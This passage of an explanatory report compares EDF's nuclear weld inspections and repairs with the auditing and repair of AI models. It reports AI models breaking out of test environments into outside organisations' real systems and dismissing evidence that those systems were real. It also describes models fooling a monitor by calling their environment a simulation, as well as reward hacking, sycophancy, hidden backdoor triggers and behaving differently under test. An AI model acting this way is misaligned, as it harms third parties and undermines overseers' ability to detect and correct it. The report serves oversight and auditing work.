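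A modest sample of the other pipes can expose a bad ranking. Suppose EDF considers 1,000 welds safe, but 20 of them have cracks. A random sample of 50 has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a sample of 150 has a 96% chance. If EDF finds a cracked weld, its theory is incomplete, and it can look at what that weld has in common with the other cracked welds.

Clément reported that by July 2023 the results had not contradicted the ranking, and that EDF planned to change its strategy if they did. By then ASN had got EDF to make one large change, committing to inspect the welds that builders had repaired during construction. ASN later extended the search to other stainless steel pipes connected to the primary circuit, where it did not expect stress corrosion but could no longer rule it out. Early checks of one such pipe, the pressuriser surge line, and of parts of the main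 coolant lines found none.

### How many checks are enough

Suppose that 5 of EDF's 56 reactors are faulty and that it inspects 12, chosen at random, with a perfect method. One of the faulty reactors has 44 chances in 56 of being outside the sample. If it is, the next has 43 chances in 55, and so on. The chance of missing all five is

(44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) / (56 × 55 × 54 × 53 × 52) = 0.28.

EDF would therefore get a clean result 28% of the time even though almost one reactor in eleven was faulty. To bring that chance below 5%, it would have to inspect 25 reactors, or 54 if only one reactor in the fleet were faulty.

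An imperfect inspection method makes a false clean result more likely. If each inspection of a faulty reactor has a 50% chance of revealing the fault, the 12 inspections will miss all five faulty reactors 56% of the time.

EDF chose the twelve reactors that were offline in May 2022 based on suspicious echoes and convenient outages. This was a better way to find cracks quickly than choosing at random, but it means this formula can't be used to draw conclusions about the other 44.

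For a language model, the unit is usually a trial, meaning one request or one attempt at a task. Let p be the chance that the fault appears in a trial, and d the chance that the check recognises it when it does. The chance of finding the fault at least once in n trials is

1 − (1 − p × d)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 uses and the check always recognises it, 30,000 trials give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the check catches only half the cases, the tester needs 60,000. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3 / (p × d) trials, where p is the fraction of uses in which the behaviour occurs and d is the fraction of those cases the check catches.

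The 95% is easy to misread. It means that a behaviour this common would escape 30,000 trials only 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that the model is free of it. How likely the fault is after a clean result also depends on how likely it was before. Suppose the developer starts with a 30% suspicion that the model has the fault at this rate, and a 70% belief that it does not have it at all. After 30,000 clean trials, the suspicion falls to

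(0.3 × 0.05) / (0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7) = 0.02, or about 2%.

If the developer had been 90% sure of the fault before the inspection, the same clean result would leave a 31% chance that it was there.

The arithmetic also applies to the inspection method. If a detector finds all 50 test cracks, its true miss rate could still be almost 6%.

People use AI models so much that even rare faults occur regularly, but testing has trouble finding them. If a model answers 100 million requests a day, a fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests appears 10,000 times a day. A tester would need about 300 million trials to be reasonably sure of seeing a fault that occurs once a day. For faults that rare, it makes more sense to examine what the model has done in actual use.

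### When trials are not independent

The formula assumes that each trial is a separate draw from the situations in which people will use the model. Tests often break this assumption because repeating a task is much easier than writing a new one.

Suppose a fault affects one in every 1,000 kinds of task and appears in 10% of attempts at those tasks, so its average rate is one in 10,000. A tester who tries 30,000 different kinds of task once each has a 95% chance of seeing the fault. A tester who tries 300 kinds 100 times each also runs 30,000 trials, but has only a 26% chance, because the 300 kinds probably don't include an affected one.

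Repeating the check can fail in a similar way. If an inspector misses half the cracks because they aren't concentrating, a second inspection should find half of the rest. But if the inspector misses them because the probe can't reach part of the weld, a second inspection with the same probe will miss them too. EDF's internal camera and electrical probe are useful because they have different blind spots from ultrasound.

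### Inspecting copies and inspecting deployments

EDF had to inspect welds one by one, but copies of one AI model version share their weights. A developer that tests 1,000 copies 30 times each therefore learns no more about the weights than one that tests a single copy 30,000 times. A checksum can confirm that the copies are identical. If a developer suspects the serving software, it must test machines running different versions of it.

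Deployments vary, so no single test setting can represent all the others, and the developer does not know every setting its customers have built.

A fleet-wide audit of an AI model should therefore test one copy in as many different situations as possible and search the records of many deployments. Tests can cover situations that have not occurred yet, while the records cover far more trials than any test programme and can include combinations of instructions, tools and long tasks that no tester thought of.

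A transcript records a model's instructions, written reasoning, answers and each use of a tool. A developer can search only the transcripts it has kept and has permission to read. When an open-weight model runs on other people's machines, the developer normally has no transcripts, so the users would have to search their own.

### Anthropic's search of its test records

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July its reviewers found signs that Claude might have reached the internet during tests that should have been sealed off from it, and the company stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

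Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed the access.

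The shared defect behind the incidents was in the test setup, as well as in how the models behaved once that setup failed. The exercises came from an evaluation partner, Irregular, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access when they did.

The six runs also show why test runs are not independent. Four of them were attempts at the same exercise by the same model, and all four affected the same organisation. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that average does little to predict the next incident because the risk was concentrated in a few faulty exercises.

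The review had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, and in August Anthropic discovered that it had missed some. While gathering material for an outside investigation, staff found another set of tests with internet access. One of these tests, run in January 2026 on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, had led to a fourth break-in that went unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. These included training records and tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

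Anthropic restarted its cyber evaluations before this work was complete. Its internal tests and those of outside partners were running again by 31 August, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A new classifier blocked attempts to leave the internal test environments, ended the task and alerted a person. Partners had to verify before each evaluation that the environment was closed, confirm that the exercise had a solution, and tell the model what was off limits. Some high-risk training environments that Anthropic had also paused were still waiting for review.

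Restarting at that point was defensible for a reason similar to EDF's for keeping reactors running under compensatory measures. The new barriers were meant to stop a model whatever caused it to misbehave, so Anthropic needed them to work but did not need to understand the behaviour fully before it resumed testing.

### How much the large scan proves

The September result covers every transcript in the set, so no incident was missed through unlucky sampling. An incident could still have gone undetected if its transcript was not in the set, if the first scan overlooked it, or if Claude read it and judged it harmless. The July review failed in the first way because its list of transcripts was incomplete.

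Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the search. If the search caught only half of all such incidents, it would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like before it ran the search. A developer can get a better estimate by planting realistic records of bad behaviour among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds. The search would have to find 59 out of 59 to show, with 95% confidence, that it catches at least 95% of cases like the planted ones. This test is equivalent to EDF's comparison with real cracks, and it has the same weakness if the planted cases are easier to spot than the real ones.

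Using Claude as a reviewer adds another difficulty, because a model may share weaknesses with the model it is checking. Anthropic found a related problem when it tested whether an existing monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the actions as allowed. When Anthropic removed this reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, the tool use and its results, it flagged about 50%.

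Removing the reasoning could also cause the search to miss some incidents. The same monitor would have flagged the internal research model's incident, but probably only because the model had identified the harm in its reasoning. A developer may need to run the search both with and without the reasoning.

The result also depends on how severe a problem had to be for Anthropic to count it. If a search finds nothing as bad as the four break-ins, there could still be many smaller problems. In a separate check of its recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found that models had used various errors in the setup of the test environments, though none led to a break-in elsewhere.

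A transcript shows what a model did, but the reason is much harder to determine. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than model failures, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements. It now thought the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued the task recklessly.

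Part of the new evidence came from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, change some of what it sees, and observe whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, it mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added clues that it had no authorisation. Resampling is similar to EDF's laboratory work, a slower examination that establishes what the suspicious cases found by a broad scan are. Other researchers can repeat the resampling because it leaves the transcript intact, whereas the laboratory work destroys the weld.

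Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within its permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

Anthropic's testing before release missed this severe problem because it never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. At a rate of 82%, two runs of such an exercise would have had a 97% chance of revealing the problem. More trials of the old exercises would not have helped much.

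### Outside scrutiny

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, led a congressional demand for information about the incidents. Anthropic replied two weeks later. In a 2 September letter, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. He asked which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that only three incidents had occurred.

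That was the right question, because the number of runs means little unless outsiders know what it leaves out. There turned out to be four. Anthropic's September account is an improvement because it describes the contents of the larger search in general terms, but outsiders still can't check whether the list is complete.

Casar also wrote that nothing in the reply suggested Anthropic would have caught the incidents on its own. The evidence supports this. Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure, and it has acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. If that sample had been a random 5% (an invented figure), it would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one of the six runs found in July.

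He also complained that nobody outside Anthropic could test its assurance that its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since reported that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it tested, and that the automatic safety check in its coding tool would have stopped two. It also released the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine one of the cases directly. Anthropic had said in July that it could not release the others yet because it needed to protect the organisations affected.

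Anthropic has also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR is to have access to transcripts from outside the periods when the incidents occurred, which should allow it to look for transcripts that Anthropic missed as well as reread those already found. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks and can be extended.

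Giving auditors access to evidence does not guarantee that the public will see it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns a different question, notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could publish its main conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under more restrictive terms for their earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from a report that Anthropic had written, and the company could veto publication, though it made no redactions.

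### Models that recognise tests, and hidden triggers

Unlike a crack, which is the same depth whether or not anyone inspects it, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Even a very large number of clean trials may therefore reveal little about how it behaves in use. In March, METR (2026) warned that Claude Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested might have weakened the results in Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model. An early version of the model had already been involved in the January incident, which Anthropic had not yet discovered.

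In Anthropic's simulated exercise, models seem to have behaved worse when they thought they were being tested, whereas the usual worry is that they behave better. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation. Their rates of 31% and 33% may therefore overstate what they would do on a real network. But Mythos 5 also took harmful actions on the real internet while writing that it was in a simulation, so a developer can't dismiss such results just because the model knew it was being tested.

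Records of real use avoid part of this problem because nobody staged the situations. A developer can also make tests more realistic, or vary the cues that reveal a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic expects all this to become harder as models improve.

The sampling arithmetic fails more completely when a model has a hidden trigger. This is an input, such as a phrase or a date, that makes an otherwise well-behaved model behave badly. For example, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to insert exploitable bugs under a certain condition. Trials without the trigger cannot reveal the fault, however many auditors run.

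A tester has almost no chance of guessing a trigger that is even slightly unusual. If the trigger is a sequence of three words, each from a list of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and 30,000 different guesses would have a 3 in 100 million chance of including the right one. A tester who knows something about how the trigger got into the model, for instance from the training data, can narrow the search a great deal. Otherwise the best option may be to search transcripts of real use, but that can find the trigger only after somebody has used it.

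## Repairing, returning to service and checking that the repair holds

EDF repaired a cracked pipe by cutting out the affected section and welding in a new one. The Cour des comptes attributes this choice to France's strict safety requirements for the primary circuit, which favoured restoring the pipes to their original condition over patching them. French rules also oblige EDF to repair flaws in the stretch of pipe that no valve can close off, and to do so immediately if a crack could become unstable, according to *Recommendations Following the Discovery of Intergranular Stress Corrosion Cracks* (2023) by WENRA, the association of Western European nuclear regulators. Replacing the section also let EDF's laboratory examine the old weld.

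### Replacing a section of pipe

EDF's *Réparation des soudures du circuit primaire impactées par la corrosion sous contrainte* (2025) describes the repair steps. Workers first clear away insulation and nearby equipment. They hang lead mats and build a sealed tent because the inside of the pipe is radioactive. They then measure the pipe's exact position, clamp it in place and cut out the affected section with a machine that travels around the pipe. They close the open ends with shielded plugs.

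To fit the new section, the team bevels the ends of the old pipe, lines up the two parts and welds them. A welder usually makes the first passes by hand, and a remotely operated machine does the rest. The team then takes radiographs of the welds, checks that the inside of the pipe is clean and measures its position again.

Repairing one section, with two welds, results in a collective radiation dose of about 30 person-millisieverts, which is the sum of the doses received by everyone involved. Cutting and welding account for roughly half of that. EDF repaired 74 welds in 2022, 228 in 2023 and 49 in 2024, and the work in 2023 resulted in a collective dose of about 2,600 person-millisieverts.

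The peak in 2023 came from EDF's decision to replace the most susceptible pipes in the P'4 and N4 reactors without waiting to find cracks. EDF finished the replacements in the first quarter of 2024, according to its *Rapport annuel d'information du public relatif aux installations nucléaires de base* (2026). The decision made sense in 2022, when the new ultrasonic method was barely in use and a clean reading was weak evidence that a pipe was sound. It also let EDF plan the work instead of extending an outage each time an inspector found a crack. But workers received a dose of radiation while replacing some pipes that may have been sound.

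A new weld shrinks as it cools, just as the old one did, so it can crack for the same reason. EDF therefore switched to a narrower bevel, which needs less molten metal. The narrowest design reduced the metal per weld from 5.4 kg to 2.0 kg, the number of passes from 47 to 19, and the shrinkage of the joint from more than 10 mm to 4.9 mm.

Two other treatments change the inner surface of the weld. EDF can grind it flush, which removes the ridge where cracks tend to start, and its laboratory had found no stress corrosion in welds finished this way. EDF can also squeeze the pipe from outside with a large clamp, a process called MSIP, which leaves the inner metal around the weld permanently compressed. Plants abroad have used MSIP since 1986, but EDF began qualifying it only in 2023.

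EDF made many of the new welds before these treatments were ready, so it is going back to treat welds made between 2022 and 2024, and expects to finish in 2028. The Cour des comptes reports a budget of €273 million for 2026–2028 to prevent the cracks from coming back. Doing the work twice is expensive, but waiting until EDF had settled on a better weld would have meant keeping reactors offline or running them with suspect pipes.

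### The crack at Penly 1

The worst crack was in a safety injection pipe on the hot leg of Penly 1. EDF had thought the pipe's layout made it insensitive to stress corrosion (Nuclear Engineering International, 2023). The crack ran for 155 mm, about a quarter of the way around the pipe, and was 23 mm deep in a wall 27 mm thick. Other published figures for the wall range from 25 to 30 mm, so between 2 and 7 mm of metal was left.

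ASN said there was no longer any way to demonstrate that the pipe would hold. It rated the event level 2 on the 0-to-7 international nuclear event scale, and the related findings at other reactors level 1.

The builders had repaired this weld twice, once because the pipes were out of line and once because of a welding flaw. EDF had already added repaired welds to its routine inspection programme in October 2022, with 269 in the safety injection and residual heat removal systems and 100 on the pressuriser line. An ultrasonic check late that year measured the crack at about 20 mm deep, and the laboratory later measured it at 23.04 mm. The error of roughly 3 mm was much larger than the 1 mm allowance engineers normally add, but it did not change the decision.

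ASN asked EDF to revise its strategy, and on 10 March 2023 EDF submitted a new inspection programme. EDF (2023) ranked the repaired welds by how severe the repair was, with the most sensitive first. It planned to check all but three of the most sensitive welds by the end of 2023, and those three in early 2024. It would check 90% of all repaired welds by the end of 2024 and the rest in 2025. EDF would report its progress to ASN and IRSN every six weeks.

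These inspections found three large cracks that could have made a pipe fail under high loads, according to ASN's report on 2024. That is about one for every 90 repaired welds in the two systems. Replacing every repaired weld would therefore have removed many sound ones, but ignoring them all would have left a few dangerous ones in service. At Penly 2, inspectors also found a thermal fatigue crack 12 mm deep in another repaired weld where, according to WENRA, nobody had expected that kind of damage.

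The deepest stress corrosion cracks in the fleet were in welds that had already been repaired. A repair can remove the original flaw but create the conditions for a worse one, which may go unnoticed for decades.

### Did a replaced pipe crack again at Civaux 2?

In June 2025, ultrasonic checks at Civaux 2 produced two suspicious echoes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, a source close to the case told the newspaper La Tribune that the affected parts had already been replaced. If so, the repair had failed within about three years.

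EDF's laboratory confirmed part of the story. On 16 June, EDF's *Phénomène de corrosion sous contrainte (CSC) détecté sur une soudure* (2025) announced stress corrosion in one weld of a residual heat removal pipe and thermal fatigue in another weld of the same pipe. EDF did not say whether either weld was new, so the claim that a replaced pipe had cracked still depends on one anonymous source.

The weld's age determines how fast the crack must have grown. Balkan Green Energy News' *French power prices jump as EDF looks into possible nuclear reactor defect* gives a depth of 2–3 mm, citing sources of the news agency Montel. Civaux 2 first supplied electricity in 1999, so a crack of that size in an original weld would fit EDF's account of slow growth. In a weld made in 2022 or later, the crack would have grown by roughly 1 mm a year, twice EDF's worst-case figure.

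EDF said that the discovery would not affect the year's output and that it showed its inspections worked. Argus Media's *Possible French nuclear reactor defects found* (2025) reported that the price of electricity for delivery the following year still rose from €62.30 to over €68 per megawatt-hour in one morning of trading, before anyone had confirmed what the echoes were.

EDF closed its special stress corrosion project at the end of 2025 and moved the monitoring into routine maintenance. In its report on 2025, ASNR considers the situation under control because EDF knows which pipes are sensitive, has inspection methods that work and can replace damaged sections. EDF can do all three without fully explaining the cracks, but ASNR still wants it to understand better when they occur. The Cour des comptes mentions two newer hypotheses, that frequent changes in reactor output strain the pipes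 and that temperature variations in the pipes play a larger part than expected.

This seems a reasonable standard for letting reactors run, provided inspections continue in the pipes that EDF considers safe. Gravelines 5, a 900 MW reactor, may already be another case to examine. In September 2026 EDF extended its outage by seven weeks after finding signs of corrosion, according to nuclear-news' *EDF Extends Reactor Outage Until January After Corrosion Signs* (2026). This may not be stress corrosion, but the reactor belongs to the group that EDF ranked as least susceptible.

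To make stress corrosion less likely in new reactors, WENRA recommends that designers choose resistant steel, limit the stress from layers of hot and cold water, and use fewer welds and shorter pipes up to the isolation valves. They should also consider the water chemistry where water stands still. Manufacturers should avoid hardening the metal and keep weld repairs to a minimum. Inspectors should be able to reach the finished welds with ultrasound. Simon said in February 2024 that EDF could still adopt most of this advice for its planned EPR2 reactors, because it had not yet signed the contracts for their pipes.

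### Four ways to repair an AI model

A developer can rarely cut a fault out of an AI model the way EDF cuts out a pipe, because what a model learns is usually spread across many weights and nobody can reliably identify the ones responsible for a given behaviour. The developer can instead return to older weights, train the current ones further, or leave them unchanged and modify the system around the model.

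| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves in the weights | What would show that it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback | Everything the faulty update added, including improvements | Every fault the older version already had | The older version fails the same tests |
| Retraining | The behaviour in situations like the training examples | Possibly the same tendency in other situations or behind a hidden trigger | The behaviour appears in new kinds of task, or returns after a little unrelated training |
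| Added classifier | Requests and answers that the classifier recognises as dangerous | The whole fault | A reworded attack gets through, or a deployment turns out to bypass the classifier |
| Changed instruction | The behaviour, for as long as the model follows the instruction | The whole fault | The behaviour returns in a long conversation or under conflicting instructions |

Rollback is the closest equivalent to cutting out a pipe, and developers can do it during training as well as after release. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before the model had learned these habits,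 and changed the training environments before continuing. Without that change, the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

The disclaimers resemble the problem with the weld at Penly 1 on a smaller scale. Anthropic had added the reward to make the model more honest, but the model learned to score well without becoming more honest. After retraining a model to remove one fault, a developer should therefore repeat the full set of release tests, not just the ones the model failed.

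Retraining is also the hardest repair to check. A hidden tendency can survive retraining, as it did in the experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, so a model can still have the fault after passing every test that resembles its retraining. Testers need to use situations that the people who did the retraining have never seen.

A classifier resembles the structural overlay, a reactor repair that EDF was preparing to use from 2026. Welders add a thick layer of metal around a cracked weld, which compresses the weld and restores the pipe's strength, but the crack stays inside. The classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June 2026 worked the same way. This can be a good repair if the new layer is strong enough on its own, but anyone who gets past a classifier finds the fault unchanged. The developer therefore has to keep testing the classifier against new attacks for as long as the model is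 in use.

The wording of an instruction can matter a lot. After its models broke into real systems during tests in 2026, Anthropic advised evaluators to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, the statement that the model has no access becomes false, and the model may conclude that whatever it reaches is part of the exercise. An instruction not to access the internet would still apply. A tester could check whether the new wording works by deliberately opening a connection to a simulated internet and counting how often the model uses it.

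For every type of repair, the number of trials has to match the improvement the developer claims. If the developer says that dangerous answers have fallen from one in 100 requests to at most one in 10,000, then 300 trials without a dangerous answer are far too few to support the claim, and the tester needs about 30,000.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

A faulty update can pass its release checks, as happened with GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them at the expense of good advice. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April to reduce the effect. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

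OpenAI explained the failure on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes had probably weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. The model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update.

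Part of the trouble was a common-mode failure, because users' approval was one of the rewards in training and also helped decide whether the result was good enough to release. People often like flattery, so the comparison test was unlikely to catch a fault that the ratings had encouraged. The testers who objected had used a different standard, so their opinion should have counted for more.

OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions and block a launch over bad behaviour even when other metrics were good. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the rate of sycophancy on prompts designed to provoke flattery had fallen from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6%. OpenAI had rolled back the April update months earlier, so the GPT-4o figure suggests that the model still flattered users fairly often after the rollback when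 a prompt encouraged it.

Checks have also moved earlier. A release test examines the finished model, when the developer has already paid for the training and wants to launch. By 2026 Anthropic was automatically reviewing training environments before and during training, so that it could catch a bad reward before a model had learned much from it. It had not noticed Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to cheat on tasks until late in that model's training.

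### Anthropic's training-environment freeze of April 2026

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than its systems could check them. A person had to judge each environment that the automatic review flagged, and faults appeared faster than staff could filter or fix them. Some environments allowed reward hacking, or earning the reward without doing the task. Anthropic also found that a fraction of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because a model could learn to hide what it is really thinking. While tracing this to several configuration errors, the company found other problems in code that had become untidy over the years.

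In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Several models can learn from the same environments, so they are a shared component, like a classifier or a software package. During the freeze, engineers rebuilt the software that runs the environments and wrote a specification that each environment had to meet. The people responsible for individual environments tested and repaired them. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and configuration errors. Each flagged environment could return only after it was fixed and passed a new review.

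The Anthropic case is the closest AI parallel to EDF's sequence of stopping, inspecting, repairing and returning to service. But Anthropic froze only the environments and did not change the models that had already learned from them. Fixing an environment keeps later models from learning a bad habit there, but it doesn't remove the habit from models that already have it. Anthropic's account doesn't list the models trained in the faulty environments. A developer would need that list to complete the repair, and would then have to test each model on it for the habits that its environment rewarded.

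Anthropic admits that the freeze also had gaps. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Other faulty environments triggered no warning. Anthropic has since been tightening the rules for dismissing a warning.

Dismissed warnings are a good place for an auditor to start, as an invented example shows. Suppose 120 of 1,000 environments are faulty. The automatic review flags 100 of these, along with 50 sound ones. Reviewers correctly dismiss the 50 false alarms but also dismiss 15 real faults. With the 20 that the review missed, 35 faulty environments stay in use. An auditor who examines 10 environments at random has about a 30% chance of finding a faulty one, compared with 94% if the 10 are drawn from the 65 dismissed warnings. Checking dismissed warnings would not reveal the 20 faults that were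 never flagged, so the auditor also needs a random sample.

To test how much harm faulty training environments can do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real ones in which it knew models could cheat. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. The experiment is good evidence that faulty environments can cause severe misbehaviour. But all 80 environments allowed cheating, whereas Anthropic flagged somewhat over 10% of its production mix, some of it for other reasons. A small share of faulty environments among many good ones could have a much weaker effect.

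Anthropic believes that its quality control may have prevented worse incidents in the summer, and that gaps in that control may have contributed to the break-ins the company found in July. Both are plausible, but Anthropic's account does not separate the training that the models involved received before the freeze from what they received afterwards, so the break-ins are weak evidence of whether the new review worked.

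### Conditions for return to service

A repair record can look complete but omit something important. In October 2025, ASNR inspected Civaux 1, where contractors were squeezing welds with the MSIP clamp. In its *Lettre de suite de l'inspection des 20 et 21 octobre 2025* (2025), ASNR judged the work broadly satisfactory but asked EDF for seven corrections.

Contractors put spacer rings between the clamp and the pipe, because a pipe is never perfectly round and the clamp has to press evenly. For one weld, the record did not give the required thickness of the rings, but someone had still signed off the check that they were correct. The contractors also used horseshoe-shaped shims to adjust the stroke of the pistons, but the method's qualification file did not explain how to choose the number of shims. Shift handover reports were blank for several days. Workers signed each step on a tablet by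 entering a name, which did not prove who had signed.

The welds may be good, but an outsider reading the file could not confirm it, and most AI repairs have the same problem. The table lists conditions that a third party could check in either field before a system goes back into use.

| Condition | Evidence for a reactor | Evidence for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The method works for this kind of repair | A qualification file that covers every adjustment workers make | Results on tests that outsiders wrote and the developer has not trained on |
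| The repair made a measurable difference | Readings before and after, with the same equipment | The same tests on the faulty and repaired versions, including those that got worse |
| A second person checked the critical steps | The required value, the measured value and a secure signature | A log of each warning, who dismissed it and why |
| The faulty part is out of use | A record of the removed section | Checksums from each platform that serves the model |
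| Any remaining fault has a limit and a deadline | Crack depth, expected growth and the date of the repair | Failure rate, a cap on risky uses and the date of the next test |
| Later findings can reverse the decision | Scheduled inspections, including pipes considered safe | A failure rate, set in advance, at which the developer withdraws the model again |

Chronicle.lu's *Safety Authority Recommends Stress Corrosion Repairs for Cattenom Nuclear Reactor* reports that in 2022 ASN required EDF to repair two welds at Cattenom 1 before restarting the reactor, but let smaller flaws stay for a limited period because EDF had shown that the pipes with those flaws would hold. An AI developer could likewise return a model to service with a known minor fault. It would have to test the model again soon, because attackers can learn a new method in a day, whereas a crack takes years to grow.

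A developer that has seen an outside auditor's tests can train the model to pass them, even unintentionally, so the auditor needs new tests for each repair. The auditor also has to run them on the version that customers use, with its instructions, tools and classifiers. A laboratory test would not detect, for example, that a cloud platform had left out the new classifier.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot meet the condition that the faulty part is out of use. It can publish a repaired version and ask people to switch, but it cannot delete the copies they have already downloaded.

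## Preparing for the next shared fault: legal powers, reach and spare capacity

EDF could act on the cracked pipes because it owned every reactor that might have them. Its regulator had the power to force it to act, and France could buy some of the missing electricity abroad. All of this was in place before anyone scanned the first weld at Civaux. For AI models, the legal powers are newer, some copies are out of the developer's reach, and a customer may have no substitute ready.

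### When the regulator orders the checks

EDF decided on the 2022 shutdowns itself, so ASN, the regulator, did not have to order them. ASN had taken the lead in 2016, over a different shared defect. When a large steel ingot cools, carbon collects in one part of it. The forge should cut that part away, because steel with too much carbon is more brittle and less able to withstand sudden changes of temperature. Tests had found such steel in the pressure vessel of a new reactor at Flamanville. A search of the older fleet then identified 18 reactors that might have the same fault in the base of their steam generators, a thick bowl through which the primary water flows. Twelve caused the most concern because their bases came from one Japanese forge, whose steel had particularly high carbon levels.

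By October 2016, EDF had checked seven of the twelve reactors or could check them during outages. On 18 October, ASN ordered it to check the other five within three months: Civaux 1, Fessenheim 1, Gravelines 4, Tricastin 2 and Tricastin 4. EDF could not inspect the base of a steam generator while the reactor was running, so the order in effect required it to shut the reactors down.

The difference in approach may reflect the possible consequences of each fault. The reactors could survive a break in one injection line, but they had no second line of defence if the base of a steam generator broke, which EDF's safety studies assumed would never happen.

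ASN could have gone further than the checks it required in 2016. The French Environment Code lets the regulator suspend a plant provisionally when the risk is serious and imminent. It also lets the minister responsible for nuclear safety suspend a plant that poses serious risks until the operator has removed them. Requiring checks doesn't involve proving that an accident is close, which matters for a shared defect because at the start nobody knows how bad it is.

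### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission a fairly similar range of powers over general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from a developer. If these aren't enough to tell whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can request access through the model's normal interface or by other technical means, including access to the source code. A scientific panel can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission a formal alert.

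Under Article 93, the Commission can then request that a developer meet its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million.

"Systemic risk" refers to dangers from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay, so the Commission should hear about a serious shared fault even if no customer complains.

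On paper, the Commission's powers are close to those in the French system, since it can inspect a model without first proving that a disaster is imminent. It is less clear how well these powers would work against a fault that attackers can exploit within hours. The Commission has to hear the company before fining it, and the company can challenge the fine in court. The Commission can't switch off a model itself. Its powers cover only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a faulty model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, where attackers could still use it against Europeans.

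### What American officials can do

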